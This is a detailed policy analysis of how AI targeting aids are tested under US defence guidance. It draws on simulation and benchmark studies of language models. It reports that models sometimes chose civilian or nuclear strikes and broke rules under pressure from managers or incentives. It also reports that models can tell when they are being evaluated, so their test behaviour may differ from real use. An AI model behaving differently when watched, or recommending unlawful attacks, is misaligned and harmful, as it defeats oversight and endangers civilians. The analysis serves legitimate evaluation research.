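Nobody will know a targeting aid's error rate or the accuracy of its casualty forecasts unless an armed force decides to measure them. The US Department of Defense has published two guidebooks on testing such systems. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) covers AI in general. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) covers systems that act in the physical world without continuous human control. Their advice to test teams is not binding.

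Only the February guidebook applies to a targeting aid. The September guidebook excludes "human decision aids that do not physically act", so it does not cover software that proposes a warehouse as a target for a commander to approve. It does describe methods that would suit an aid, including task-by-task certification and testing after a system enters service. Testers may borrow these methods, but the department did not write them with aids in mind.

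### The data and the model

Testers start with the data, and the February guidebook distinguishes two kinds of check. Verification checks that the labels are accurate, that there are enough examples, and that nobody has tampered with the data. Validation checks that the data suit the mission, which means that they cover the conditions the system will meet and are statistically representative of them. For the warehouse classifier, verification would include checking that the buildings labelled as ammunition stores really were. Validation would include checking that the photographs came from towns like those where the force expects to fight, with a similar share of ordinary storehouses.

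Both checks matter for distinction because a classifier trained on wrong or unrepresentative labels will flag the wrong buildings. The department's table of data checks has an entry for lawfulness, but it covers only classified information, proprietary rights and privacy. A tester who follows it will learn whether the force may use an intercepted call, but not whether the label on the call follows the right legal rule. If analysts labelled every member of an armed group as a lawful target, including its cooks and clerks, the data could pass every check in the table, even though the ICRC would count many of those people as civilians.

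The department also wants developers to supply a data card, which lists where the data came from, when and why they were collected, and their known limits. Developers could easily add the legal definition behind each label. Missing labels are a harder problem. The department warns that bias is especially difficult to detect when it affects groups that the data do not identify. A targeting aid might flag relief workers far more often than other civilians, but testers cannot measure this if the data do not identify the relief workers.

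Testers then run the trained model on examples that the developers kept out of training. Besides counting errors, they should find out what the developers were trying to maximise. In the department's example, a contract rewards a company for building a chemical weapons detector that catches every attack. Training will then penalise missed attacks heavily, and the detector may raise so many false alarms that troops cannot use it. A targeting aid whose supplier earned a bonus for finding more real targets would tend to flag more civilian buildings for the same reason. Troops may find these errors harder to notice than false gas alarms, because a wrongly flagged house can look like any other entry on the target list.

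Average results can hide dangerous failures. Testers can fly an aircraft at selected speeds and heights and estimate how it performs in between, because they know from physics where performance changes suddenly, for instance near the speed of sound. No comparable theory exists for most learned models. A classifier might recognise a storehouse correctly in photographs taken at ten o'clock and at noon but mark it as an ammunition store at eleven, when a shadow falls across the door. The usual statistical test designs therefore make such systems look more predictable than they are. The department recommends testing average and worst-case performance separately. To find the worst cases, testers run an adversarial search, using each result to help choose the next input.

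Testers could aim this search at clinics, schools and bakeries, which would make it very useful for testing distinction. The search finds failures but doesn't show how common they are. If testers try 10,000 altered pictures of clinics and 40 fool the classifier, they cannot report an error rate of 0.4 per cent, because they chose the pictures to cause errors. They need a separate, representative sample to estimate how often the aid will err in a real town.

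The department calls the testing of generative models, such as a language model that drafts target nominations, a discipline "in its infancy". These models often do tasks they were not explicitly trained for, so testers may have to establish which other tasks a model does reliably, as well as how well it does the intended one. The department largely left this subject to future editions of the guidebook.

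### The whole system and its users

A good model can still perform badly once engineers connect it to other software and people. The February guidebook describes a safeguard called runtime assurance, in which a monitor examines each case as it arrives. If the model seems unreliable, perhaps because the image is unlike anything in its training data, the monitor passes the case to a simpler and more dependable method, or to a person. In a targeting aid, the monitor could send a doubtful building to an analyst instead of letting it onto the target list, which would work a little like the legal presumption of civilian status.

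Suppose the aid flags 10,000 buildings, 100 of them wrongly, and the monitor holds back 80 of the wrong flags along with 5 per cent of the right ones. Of the 9,425 flags that go through, 20 are wrong, or about one in 470, compared with one in 100 before. Analysts must examine the other 575 by hand. Testers must measure the monitor as well as the model, and if people are the fallback, testers must also consider fatigue, attention and response times.

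Trials with users come closest to testing whether officers can still apply the law. The department points out that testers can often study how people will work with a system before anyone has chosen a model. Suppose a headquarters plans to have four officers check 600 proposals a day, at ten minutes each. The checks would take 100 hours a day, or 25 hours per officer, so a tester could report that the plan is unworkable before the developers write any software. Later trials can show whether users' trust in the aid matches its reliability.

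The department acknowledges that these methods are immature. The February guidebook treats assessing the quality of a human-machine team as a new and incomplete skill, and the September one describes the available measures as "not yet comprehensive or mature". This weakness is especially serious for targeting aids, because a wrong proposal leads to a strike only if a person acts on it. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, August 2026) argues that testers should evaluate the model, its data and screens, the operators, the command structure and the pace of work together. Much of the February guidebook is consistent with that view, so the paper's criticism bears more on whether anyone follows the Pentagon's written advice than on the advice itself.

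### Tests in realistic conditions, and afterwards

The tests described so far are mostly developmental, meaning that they take place while engineers can still change the design. In operational tests, typical users operate the system in realistic conditions. The established purpose of these tests is to find out whether a system is effective, suitable for its users and able to survive in combat. An aid that found 90 of 100 hidden rocket launchers in an exercise could look very effective if nobody counted the farm trailers it had also flagged. The exercise yields evidence about distinction only if the organisers include civilian objects and count how many the aid wrongly flags. To learn anything about proportionality, they would also need to know how many people the exercise scenario placed in each building, to check the aid's forecasts.

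The department's general test policies have lagged behind its guidebooks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, found in December 2025 that these policies did not fully follow leading practices such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that GAO made 13 recommendations.

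Testing also has to continue after an aid enters service, because some models keep learning and conditions in the war change. Practice seems uneven. In the summer of 2025, the GAO asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each, including automatic target recognition. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), seven respondents said they would monitor the system's outputs continuously, and three did not know whether anyone would. Four said their offices had not identified any operational risks. The GAO cautioned that ten cases cannot show how common these gaps are across the Pentagon.

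Australia's functional review links testing to the law more closely than the American process does, because it starts from a targeting rule and then examines the system's performance against it. In the United States, Wood and Hamilton explain, the legal review, the senior policy review, and test and evaluation are separate processes that draw on the same evidence. If the military requirements for a targeting aid do not mention clinics, American testers may never count how many clinics it flags, and the lawyer will have no figure to assess. Starting from the rule makes that omission less likely, at least for autonomous weapons, to which the Australian method applies.

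### Does Directive 3000.09 cover an aid?

For autonomous weapons, the Pentagon adds a review by senior officials under Directive 3000.09. Before formal development begins, a panel must verify four things, which the Department of Defense lists in its February guidebook:

- The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force.
- The weapon completes an attack within the time the commander intended, and otherwise seeks new orders or stops.
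- The design and the planned use take account of the "risk to non-targets".
- The test plans are sufficient, given the harm that an unintended attack could do.

A second review before fielding checks that the testing was adequate and complete, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it does not work as intended. Of these requirements, the one about non-targets is the closest to distinction, but it is looser, since non-targets presumably include friendly troops, and it does not specify an acceptable error rate.

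A targeting aid whose proposals a person approves probably falls outside this review. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one meant to engage only targets selected by an operator, as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). A homing missile that a commander launches at the warehouse fits this definition. The software that put the warehouse on the list is a separate product, which is hard to call a weapon under this wording.

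The Maven Smart System, which sends automatic fire orders to the artillery, is a harder case. The Pentagon could treat the software and the guns as one semi-autonomous weapon, and the directive's general policy would then apply. That policy requires rigorous software checks, realistic tests and room for human judgement for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It is unclear whether senior officials would also have to review the combination. The February guidebook describes their review as one for autonomous weapons, while Wood and Hamilton say it also covers semi-autonomous ones.

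Some analysts want to change the definitions. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, would rather update them than overhaul them, and complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The CSIS proposal would bring much more software under the directive. But a supplier could still argue that its product only recommends targets and that the commander selects them, so a definition meant to cover targeting aids would have to mention recommendations.

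### What the June 2026 memorandum ordered

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the defence secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to have it reviewed every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The update must ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command" and must agree with the memorandum's general policy. The memorandum does not specify whether the updated directive should cover targeting aids, or whether it should tighten, loosen or drop the senior review.

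Several other orders in the memorandum affect testing.

| Order | Due | Possible effect on a targeting aid |
|---|---|---|
| Update Directive 3000.09 | 3 September 2026 | Could extend the directive to aids or leave them outside |
| Issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems | 3 September 2026 | Could set rules for aids that are not weapons |
| Revise purchasing so that the newest models from several suppliers arrive quickly | 3 October 2026 | More models to test, in less time |
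| Submit standard methods for testing AI to White House officials for review | 3 October 2026 | Could make results from different aids comparable |

The department does not appear to have published a revised directive by early December 2026, though it may have issued one without making it public. Nearly three weeks after the deadline, Wood and Hamilton still used the existing senior review as their main example. The testing methods may also remain unpublished, because the memorandum provides for publication only "where appropriate".

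The memorandum aims to speed up adoption and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but parts of it could help testers. It requires AI systems to be reliable and robust, and its definition of robustness includes performance outside the intended operating conditions, so a test that met the definition would have to cover at least some distribution shift. The memorandum also forbids suppliers to make material changes to a system without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule's stated aim is to stop companies from disabling tools that troops depend on, but it would also prevent a supplier from silently replacing a model that testers had already examined.

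NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the existing directive does not cover the use of AI or specific protocols for testing it. The update could add such protocols, and an annual review would let officials revise them as the models change. Officials could just as easily use the review to relax the protocols, and because the directive is only a policy, the department can change it without asking Congress.

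The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to put part of that policy into law. Its draft of the defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027, completed on 10 June, would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". Relevant systems would also have to allow commanders and operators to keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. These provisions will bind the department only if both chambers pass them and the president signs the bill, but they would then outlast any revision of the directive. However, testers cannot measure whether judgment is "appropriate" as they could measure a minimum time for each approval or a share of planted errors that officers must catch.

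Another measure drafted in Congress would require the defence secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of waiving the directive's requirements, and to explain the reason and the expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. If the directive does not cover an aid, the department needs no waiver, so the committees would not be notified.

### Fewer people to check the results

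The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has independently overseen the Pentagon's operational tests for more than four decades. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and to end its contractor support within seven days. He expected this to save $300 million a year and make the armed forces more efficient. Staffing later partly recovered, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*.

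GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its list. Staff told the auditors that they had received more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They thought the cuts made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented operational shortfalls. Such a shortfall would be particularly harmful in a targeting aid, because a commander who does not know that the aid confuses two kinds of building has no reason to order an extra check. Staff also worried that the services might use a faster purchasing route, the "middle tier of acquisition", to avoid some operational tests.

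*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the division overseeing responsible use of AI across the department had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. By then the department had counted 378 uses of AI. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, the department's January 2026 strategy changed the meaning of "Responsible AI" to include using models free from suppliers' usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. If suppliers can no longer keep their models out of targeting, the department's own testers become a more important safeguard, and the understaffed division should be supporting them.

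The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which helps American forces reduce civilian harm, also shrank from about 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to the department's annual report to Congress, which Shoker and Dorsey cite. Such specialists could tell testers which civilian buildings to include in an exercise and which mistakes have killed people before.

### A 97 per cent saving

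According to the same annual report, the Center developed a "civilian environment layer" for the Maven Smart System and an AI assistant called AskSage, which cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 per cent during an Army exercise.

Saving this much time could help civilians, because a three-minute check is usually feasible when the target will move within the hour, while a 100-minute check may not be. Shoker and Dorsey argue that technology can raise the legal standard when it makes further precautions feasible. If they are right, a force that has this tool will find it harder to excuse attacking without using it.

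The figure measures speed but not accuracy. Suppose the exercise area contained 40 schools, clinics and shelters. Staff working by hand might have found 38 of them in 100 minutes, while staff using the tool found 30 in three minutes. The tool would have saved 97 per cent of the time but raised the number of missed sites from two to ten. It might equally have helped staff find all 40. To find out, the organisers would need a correct list of the sites so that they could count the missed sites and false entries under each method. They would then have to repeat the comparison elsewhere, because a tool that works in a well-mapped training area may do worse in a city full of displaced families.

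The effect on civilians also depends on how the force uses the time it saves. In five hours, a team could check three neighbourhoods by the old method or 100 by the new one. If the force still attacks in only three, the team can recheck each one repeatedly until shortly before the strike. If the force attacks in all 100, each gets a single check. Even if the tool missed only as many sites per neighbourhood as staff did before, the total number of missed sites would be about 33 times as high. Shoker and Dorsey fear this second outcome because the department presents the tool's benefit as speed. An exercise report could address the concern by stating how many planned strikes the staff cancelled or changed because of what they found.

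### Who should have to prove what?

Shoker and Dorsey want states to be required to show, before using a targeting aid, that it can operate within the law, and to do so in a way that others can verify. Independent auditors would examine both the software and how people work with it, and companies would supply the information the state needs. Shoker and Dorsey object to the present arrangement, in which the public has to trust assurances and look for evidence of harm afterwards.

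They support their case with the war in Iran, where American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days with AI targeting aids. Airwars documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran during roughly the same period. That toll doesn't show what the aids contributed, because nobody knows how many civilians would have died in a similar campaign without them. This lack of evidence also undermines the opposite claim, in the opening of NSPM-11, that AI can enable operations that "minimize harm to civilians". If neither side can measure the effect, it is reasonable to ask the side that wants to use the system for evidence.

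Deciding how much proof to demand is difficult. The Department of Defense accepts that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, and each additional type of building or terrain requires more trials. Neither a targeting aid nor a staff of human analysts could pass a test that required certainty about every future war. The proposal becomes workable if the state has to prove a narrow claim, such as a maximum error rate when the aid proposes artillery pieces in open country as targets, and then limits the aid to that use.

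Wood and Hamilton are more concerned about time. They argue that if a review begins only when a system is ready for use, the force falls behind the technology, and engineers have to rework every version they have already built on top of any defect the reviewers find. They plan to avoid both problems by embedding advisers in defence firms. They do not simply want fewer rules, and they note that many rules that seem unnecessary exist because of past accidents, some of them deadly.

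The two proposals are compatible because advisers could help a firm plan the right tests from the start, and the government could still refuse to use the aid until it had satisfactory results. Without that government check, Wood and Hamilton's plan offers civilians little assurance, because the advisers cannot stop a sale. The plan also suits purpose-built software better than general-purpose models. An adviser at a language-model company may never see the instructions a targeting cell writes for the model, the intelligence files it searches, or how many proposals each officer must check.

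Shoker and Dorsey have the stronger argument about who should carry the burden. The armed force chooses how to use the aid, has access to the classified records needed to test it, and must obey the law of war. A member of parliament or the family of someone killed in a strike cannot do that testing. But Shoker and Dorsey's proposal requires auditors who are independent of the units that want the aid and have the clearance and skill to question the results. In the United States, the operational test office could do some of that work, though in June 2026 it was still analysing whether it had enough people for the programmes it already oversees.

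## What do tests of general-purpose models show?

The Pentagon's guidebook leaves most guidance on testing generative models to future editions. Much of the public evidence about these models therefore comes from university researchers. Some run the models in simulated wars and count the civilian targets the models choose. Others ask the models questions about the law of war. Good models answer these questions well, but even they sometimes recommend unlawful attacks. Neither kind of test measures the error rate of a targeting aid that an armed force builds from the same model.

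### Ninety simulated crises

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1 in 90 simulated crises. Each model played 30, with ten each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East. In each crisis, six copies of one model each led an unnamed country through 14 turns of an air war. On each turn, every copy explained its reasoning and chose up to three actions from a fixed list of 30. A narrator model then summarised what had happened.

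Fifteen of the 30 actions were strikes. Five were on military targets, five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on "dual-use" targets such as a bridge or a power station, which serve both soldiers and civilians. The law has no dual-use category, so whether a strike on one is lawful depends on the circumstances. Drinkall's civilian and dual-use target rates are the average number of strikes per simulation on each type of target.

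Each civilian or dual-use target also had a fixed casualty value, which Drinkall set by averaging the civilian casualties in three real attacks from the past decade. The values ran from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. A model's mean casualty value is the average over all the civilian and dual-use strikes it chose.

| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation | Mean casualty value, turns 1–4 | Mean casualty value, turns 10–14 |
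|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 | 24.9 | 37.4 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 16.83 | 13.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 | 12.5 | 23.3 |

GPT-4o, Gemini and LLaMA all chose civilian targets in some simulations. LLaMA did so in clearly more of them than the other two, while the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini could be due to chance. The region had no measurable effect on civilian strikes. Across all models, the mean casualty value rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

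These percentages are easy to misread because one simulation allowed up to 252 choices (six countries, 14 turns, three actions). If the copies used all of them, about 1.4 per cent of LLaMA's choices and 0.4 per cent of Gemini's were civilian strikes. A program choosing from the menu at random would have made about 42 civilian strikes per simulation, so the models mostly avoided them.

When a model did choose civilian targets, it tended to do so repeatedly within the same simulation. Gemini's average of 0.90 civilian strikes per simulation comes from 27 strikes, all in five of the 30 simulations. If the strikes had been scattered at random, about 18 simulations would have contained at least one. All three models averaged roughly five civilian strikes in each simulation that had any, possibly because every copy reads a summary of what the others have just done, so the first strike on a city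 may make a second more likely. A targeting aid that reads its own earlier nominations could make repeated errors in the same way, and a low average error rate would then hide occasional days with many errors.

### What the menu and the casualty values leave out

Drinkall acknowledges that making half of the menu options strikes may have encouraged aggression. A more basic limit is that the menu labels a hospital as a hospital, so the models never had to identify a building, which is the task a targeting aid is supposed to help with. The experiment measures how willing the models are to attack targets they are told are civilian, and therefore provides almost no evidence about false positives. An officer would presumably reject a nomination labelled "refugee camp", so the greater danger is that the aid labels a refugee camp as a barracks.

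The casualty values are even cruder. A strike on the hospital counts as 210 at any hour and with any weapon, even if the staff have evacuated it. The average can also rise without any civilian strikes, for instance if a model switches from bridges (5) to railway stations (30), although Drinkall found that civilian strikes became more frequent in later turns. Like other casualty counts, the values cannot show whether any harm was excessive, and Drinkall presents them only as a way to compare models. No humans played, so nobody can tell whether officers given the same menu would have done better.

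Drinkall adapted the design from Rivera and colleagues (2024), who put eight model-run countries into crises and scored how far they escalated. A newer study of escalation, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), had GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini play out nuclear crises. Claude crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use in 86 per cent of its games but never started an all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war in 14 per cent of its games, but each time a rule that simulated accidents had pushed the conflict beyond the level the model chose. These studies measure escalation rather than distinction, but the accident rule shows how much a model's score can depend on the game's design.

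### Newer models and legal questions

The makers of Drinkall's three models have since replaced them, so the percentages come from systems that a force would be unlikely to choose today. Two studies from 2026 test models on the law more directly, and one covers more recent models.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on American documents about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. GPT-4o scored 95.4 per cent, but it chose civilian targets in about a third of Drinkall's simulations.

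One of the questions helps to explain this. A unit has found a target whose destruction would probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the civilian harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can pick that answer by recognising the rule, without deciding whether 15 deaths would be excessive. The two results also conflict less than they seem to, because a model that is right 95% of the time will probably make a mistake somewhere in a simulation with 252 choices.

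*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in January and February 2026 on 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. The models were asked to recommend a course of action. Three experts in military law had turned the legal rules into checklists. The compliance score measures how often a model's recommendation respected a legal constraint when one applied.

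| Models | Compliance score |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% |
| Three large open models | 75.6% to 82.2% |
| Three models small enough for a laptop | 31.0% to 38.5% |

Models that mentioned more of the relevant constraints also complied more often. Li and colleagues infer from this that most violations came from overlooking a rule rather than defying it. The small models often approved strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected.

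This study is better evidence about a targeting aid than a test that offers a menu of labelled targets, because the models had to identify the legal problem without prompting. Its scoring is weaker than its design, because three language models judged the answers by majority vote and all three were also being tested. In a check on 27 scenarios, the two best judges each agreed with human experts on 25. That is an error rate of about 7 per cent, almost as high as the 8 per cent violation rate measured for the best model. With so few cases, the judges' true rate of agreement could plausibly be between 76 and 99 per cent. Voting may have removed some of these errors. The study can still separate a model that scores 92 per cent from one that scores 31, but the order of the top three is uncertain.

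Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38 per cent. Academics and officers surveyed by Statman and colleagues disagreed about when force becomes disproportionate, so three other experts might have written a stricter or looser checklist and produced different scores.

### Why a good result may not carry over

Users can give a general-purpose model many different tasks, whereas an image classifier always does the same one. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reports that Palantir's MetaConstellation, which combines data from satellites, radars and social media, lets staff ask questions in plain English. An analyst might ask for a summary of last night's reports, then whether two addresses belong to the same man, then who commands the local armed group. A low error rate on summaries is no evidence that the system answers the other two questions accurately,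 and testers cannot draw a representative sample of questions that users have not yet thought of.

A model may also give different answers to the same question. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) compared models' written answers to a simulated crisis and found that each model tended to give answers that differed in meaning. GPT-4 was the least consistent of the models tested. If an aid flags a particular house in one run out of ten, a test that runs each case once will miss the problem nine times in ten.

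Wording and pressure also change models' behaviour, though the clearest recent evidence comes from civilian work. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that, under neutral instructions, models acting as agents broke copyright rules about as often as people did. When both were told to respect intellectual property, the agents were much more likely than people to pick protected material. Pressure from users also made violations more frequent. A targeting aid could likewise behave well when an officer asks whether a building is a lawful target and less well when a superior demands 50 targets by noon, so testers would have to try both kinds of request.

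Intelligence reports often contradict each other. When Li and colleagues replaced 40 per cent of the tactical information in their scenarios with conflicting reports, Claude Opus 4.6's score for tactical quality fell from 0.84 to 0.48. Removing the same share of the information lowered it only to 0.74. The models tended to follow one report and ignore the other. The score measures things such as timing and the choice of priority targets, not legality, but verifying a target consists largely of reconciling conflicting reports. A test whose case files contain only consistent reports will therefore overstate how well the aid performs in real use.

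Soldiers may use a different version of a model from the one researchers tested. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes Claude, released one model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, blocks certain high-risk tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 lifts some of those blocks for a few trusted partners. Anthropic has also built custom models for national security customers, and Scale AI adapted Meta's LLaMA 3 for military use as Defense LLaMA.

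GPT-5.4 Pro refused to answer 25 of the 136 *WARBENCH* scenarios (18.4 per cent), and its compliance score covers only the others. A military version that no longer refused would answer those 25 as well, and the published score does not show how lawful those answers would be. The three commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict but none set in the former Soviet Union. Compressing a model so that it can run on a small computer can also lower its compliance. The most compressed version of the smallest LLaMA model complied with the law 7.5 per cent of the time, down from 31.0 per cent.

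Some test material may also be in the models' training data. Li and colleagues built their scenarios from public databases of wars and legal cases, and discarded any scenario that a model seemed to recall. But the more rigorous of their two checks needs access to a model's internal probabilities, so they could run it only on the open models. The three highest scores came from models they could not check this way. Once researchers publish a set of questions, it can end up in the training data of later models.

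*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) reports that leading models could distinguish test transcripts from records of real use much better than chance, though not as well as people could. A war between six unnamed countries, with a refugee camp on the list of possible targets, is easy to recognise as an exercise. A model that recognised it might behave more carefully than it would in real use, or it might behave worse because an exercise harms nobody. Nobody yet knows which is more common in targeting tests, so testers cannot simply adjust the scores to compensate.

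### Testing one fixed configuration

All of this counts against vouching for a general-purpose model as a whole, but an armed force does not need to do that. It can freeze one version, fix the instructions, choose the data sources and have operators fill in a form instead of typing free text. For the warehouse at the edge of town, the model could read the surveillance reports, return one of three answers (ammunition store, not an ammunition store, or not enough information) and quote the sentences it relied on. Testers could then run the whole system on a large sample of known cases and count the false positives, as they would for an image classifier.

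Wood and colleagues argue that a criticism of one kind of military AI often does not apply to another, and that debates should be about particular systems and their uses. By that reasoning, if a model performed badly when playing the leader of an imaginary country, that is no reason to reject it for sorting reports about warehouses.

Some evidence suggests that a narrower task helps. In *WARBENCH*, five models that assessed the legality of decisions in their own way matched the human experts 71.1 per cent of the time on average. With the experts' checklist, they matched them on 88.9 per cent of the same cases, and the share of lawful decisions that they wrongly judged unlawful fell from 20.0 to 6.2 per cent. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency* similarly found that models answered more consistently when they had to respond to a specific incident, perhaps because there were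 fewer reasonable things to say.

A model's settings can also affect how often it commits violations. When Li and colleagues switched on the models' reasoning modes, in which a model works through the problem before answering, Claude Opus 4.6's violation rate fell from 8.0 to 5.5 per cent. A force could keep that setting fixed and include it in the test.

| Difficulty | What a fixed configuration changes | What remains |
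|---|---|---|
| Open-ended tasks | The form allows one task, which testers can sample. | Staff may put their other questions to a different chatbot. |
| Wording and pressure | The instructions stay the same. | The reports still vary in style, quality and urgency. |
| A different military version | Testers use the version that the force will use. | Each update needs a new test. |
| Test items in the training data | Testers can use classified cases, or cases that are newer than the model. | Such cases are few, and someone must establish the right answers. |
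| Recognition of tests | Test cases arrive in the same format as real ones. | Staged cases may still look artificial. |

For a narrow task with checkable answers, using a fixed configuration removes most of the extra difficulty of testing a general-purpose model. The remaining difficulty is mostly that of testing any targeting aid, including the thousands of trials needed to support a claim of a very low error rate. But the model may not follow its instructions, even when they are fixed. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested something close to a fixed configuration. It set up twelve models as purchasing assistants, with an environmental rule in their standing instructions and a list on which the approved suppliers cost nearly twice as much as the others. Financial incentives, demands from managers and pressure from employees each led to large numbers of violations, and the models'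 scores on standard benchmarks did not predict which models would comply.

A force that does not want its aid to nominate people should therefore not rely on instructing the model not to. Ordinary software outside the model can reject any nomination that is not a building, and testers can check that software separately. Testers should also include hurried and insistent messages in the trials, since these are normal in a wartime headquarters.

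A general-purpose model is appealing because staff can use it for whatever comes up, but under this approach a force that wants to use one for twelve tasks has to define and test twelve configurations. If the force restricts the model to a single task, a purpose-built classifier might work as well. A form also doesn't help much with proportionality, because testers would still have no agreed answer to check the output against in most of the cases that matter.

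### What suppliers test and promise

A force cannot assume that its supplier has already done some of this testing. According to Shoker and Dorsey, AI companies set most of their own safety standards, and they do not test for international law or military decision support when deciding whether a model is safe enough to sell. Laws that require companies to assess "catastrophic risks", such as the one in Illinois, build on the companies' own earlier commitments. Those commitments have focused on dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and have left out targeting aids.

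Anthropic's published tests partly support this. Its report on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers, among other things, the models' cyber abilities and the risk that they act against their developers' intentions. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models*, published in September 2026, is more relevant to targeting. It tested how well Anthropic's models could locate people from fragments of information and design drones to hit moving targets. On some tasks, the models did what only a few highly trained experts could do before. Anthropic treats these abilities as a misuse risk that calls for safeguards. They are not evidence of distinction, because a model that is good at finding people can find a civilian as easily as a fighter.

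Suppliers can also limit how customers use a model, which led to a public dispute in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted contracts that allowed "any lawful use". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop exclusions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that today's leading models are too unreliable for such weapons. The government then declared the company a supply chain risk.

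The Pentagon based that label on two different laws, and the courts have so far disagreed about it. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*), so the Pentagon can continue to remove Claude from its systems. On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, and in late November Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thought the full court would probably agree to one.

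Neither side's terms cover targeting aids in much detail. Anthropic's exclusion covers only fully autonomous weapons, not aids whose proposals a person approves. Amodei lists intelligence analysis and operational planning among the military's existing uses of Claude. "Any lawful use" lets the customer decide what is lawful and sets no standard of accuracy. A model that consistently mistook civilian buildings for military ones could therefore satisfy either contract.

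The dispute matters for anyone who wants to test a fixed configuration. The majority in Washington accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude's design to stop it from doing work that the contract allowed. Such a change would make earlier test results out of date, whatever the motive. A force can rely on the June 2026 memorandum's ban on unapproved material changes, and it can also protect itself by running its own frozen copy.

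Amodei offered to help move the Pentagon's work to another company if it dropped Claude, but Claude's test results would not apply to the new company's model. The three models in Drinkall's study behaved differently under identical rules, and *WARBENCH* also found differences between models that received the same scenarios. If a force has measured the false positives of a targeting aid built on Claude and then replaces Claude with another company's model, it has to measure them again, even if the form stays the same.

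## Does human approval make the evidence stronger or weaker?

The person who approves or rejects an aid's proposals may catch most of its errors or almost none, and testing the software and the staff separately cannot show which. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave some doctors a language model and left others with their usual resources. The doctors with the model did not diagnose significantly better, although the model alone outscored both groups. This result supports Shoker and Dorsey's view that testers should study the person and the aid together, at the pace of real operations.

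### How many errors get through

Suppose an aid makes 1,000 proposals and 100 are wrong. Reviewers who catch 70 per cent of the wrong ones let 30 through, while hurried reviewers who catch 30 per cent let 70 through. The software is the same in both cases, so tests of the software alone would not show the difference.

| | Unhurried reviewers | Hurried reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals caught | 70 | 30 |
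| Wrong proposals approved | 30 | 70 |
| Share of approved targets that are wrong, if reviewers reject no right ones | 3.2% | 7.2% |

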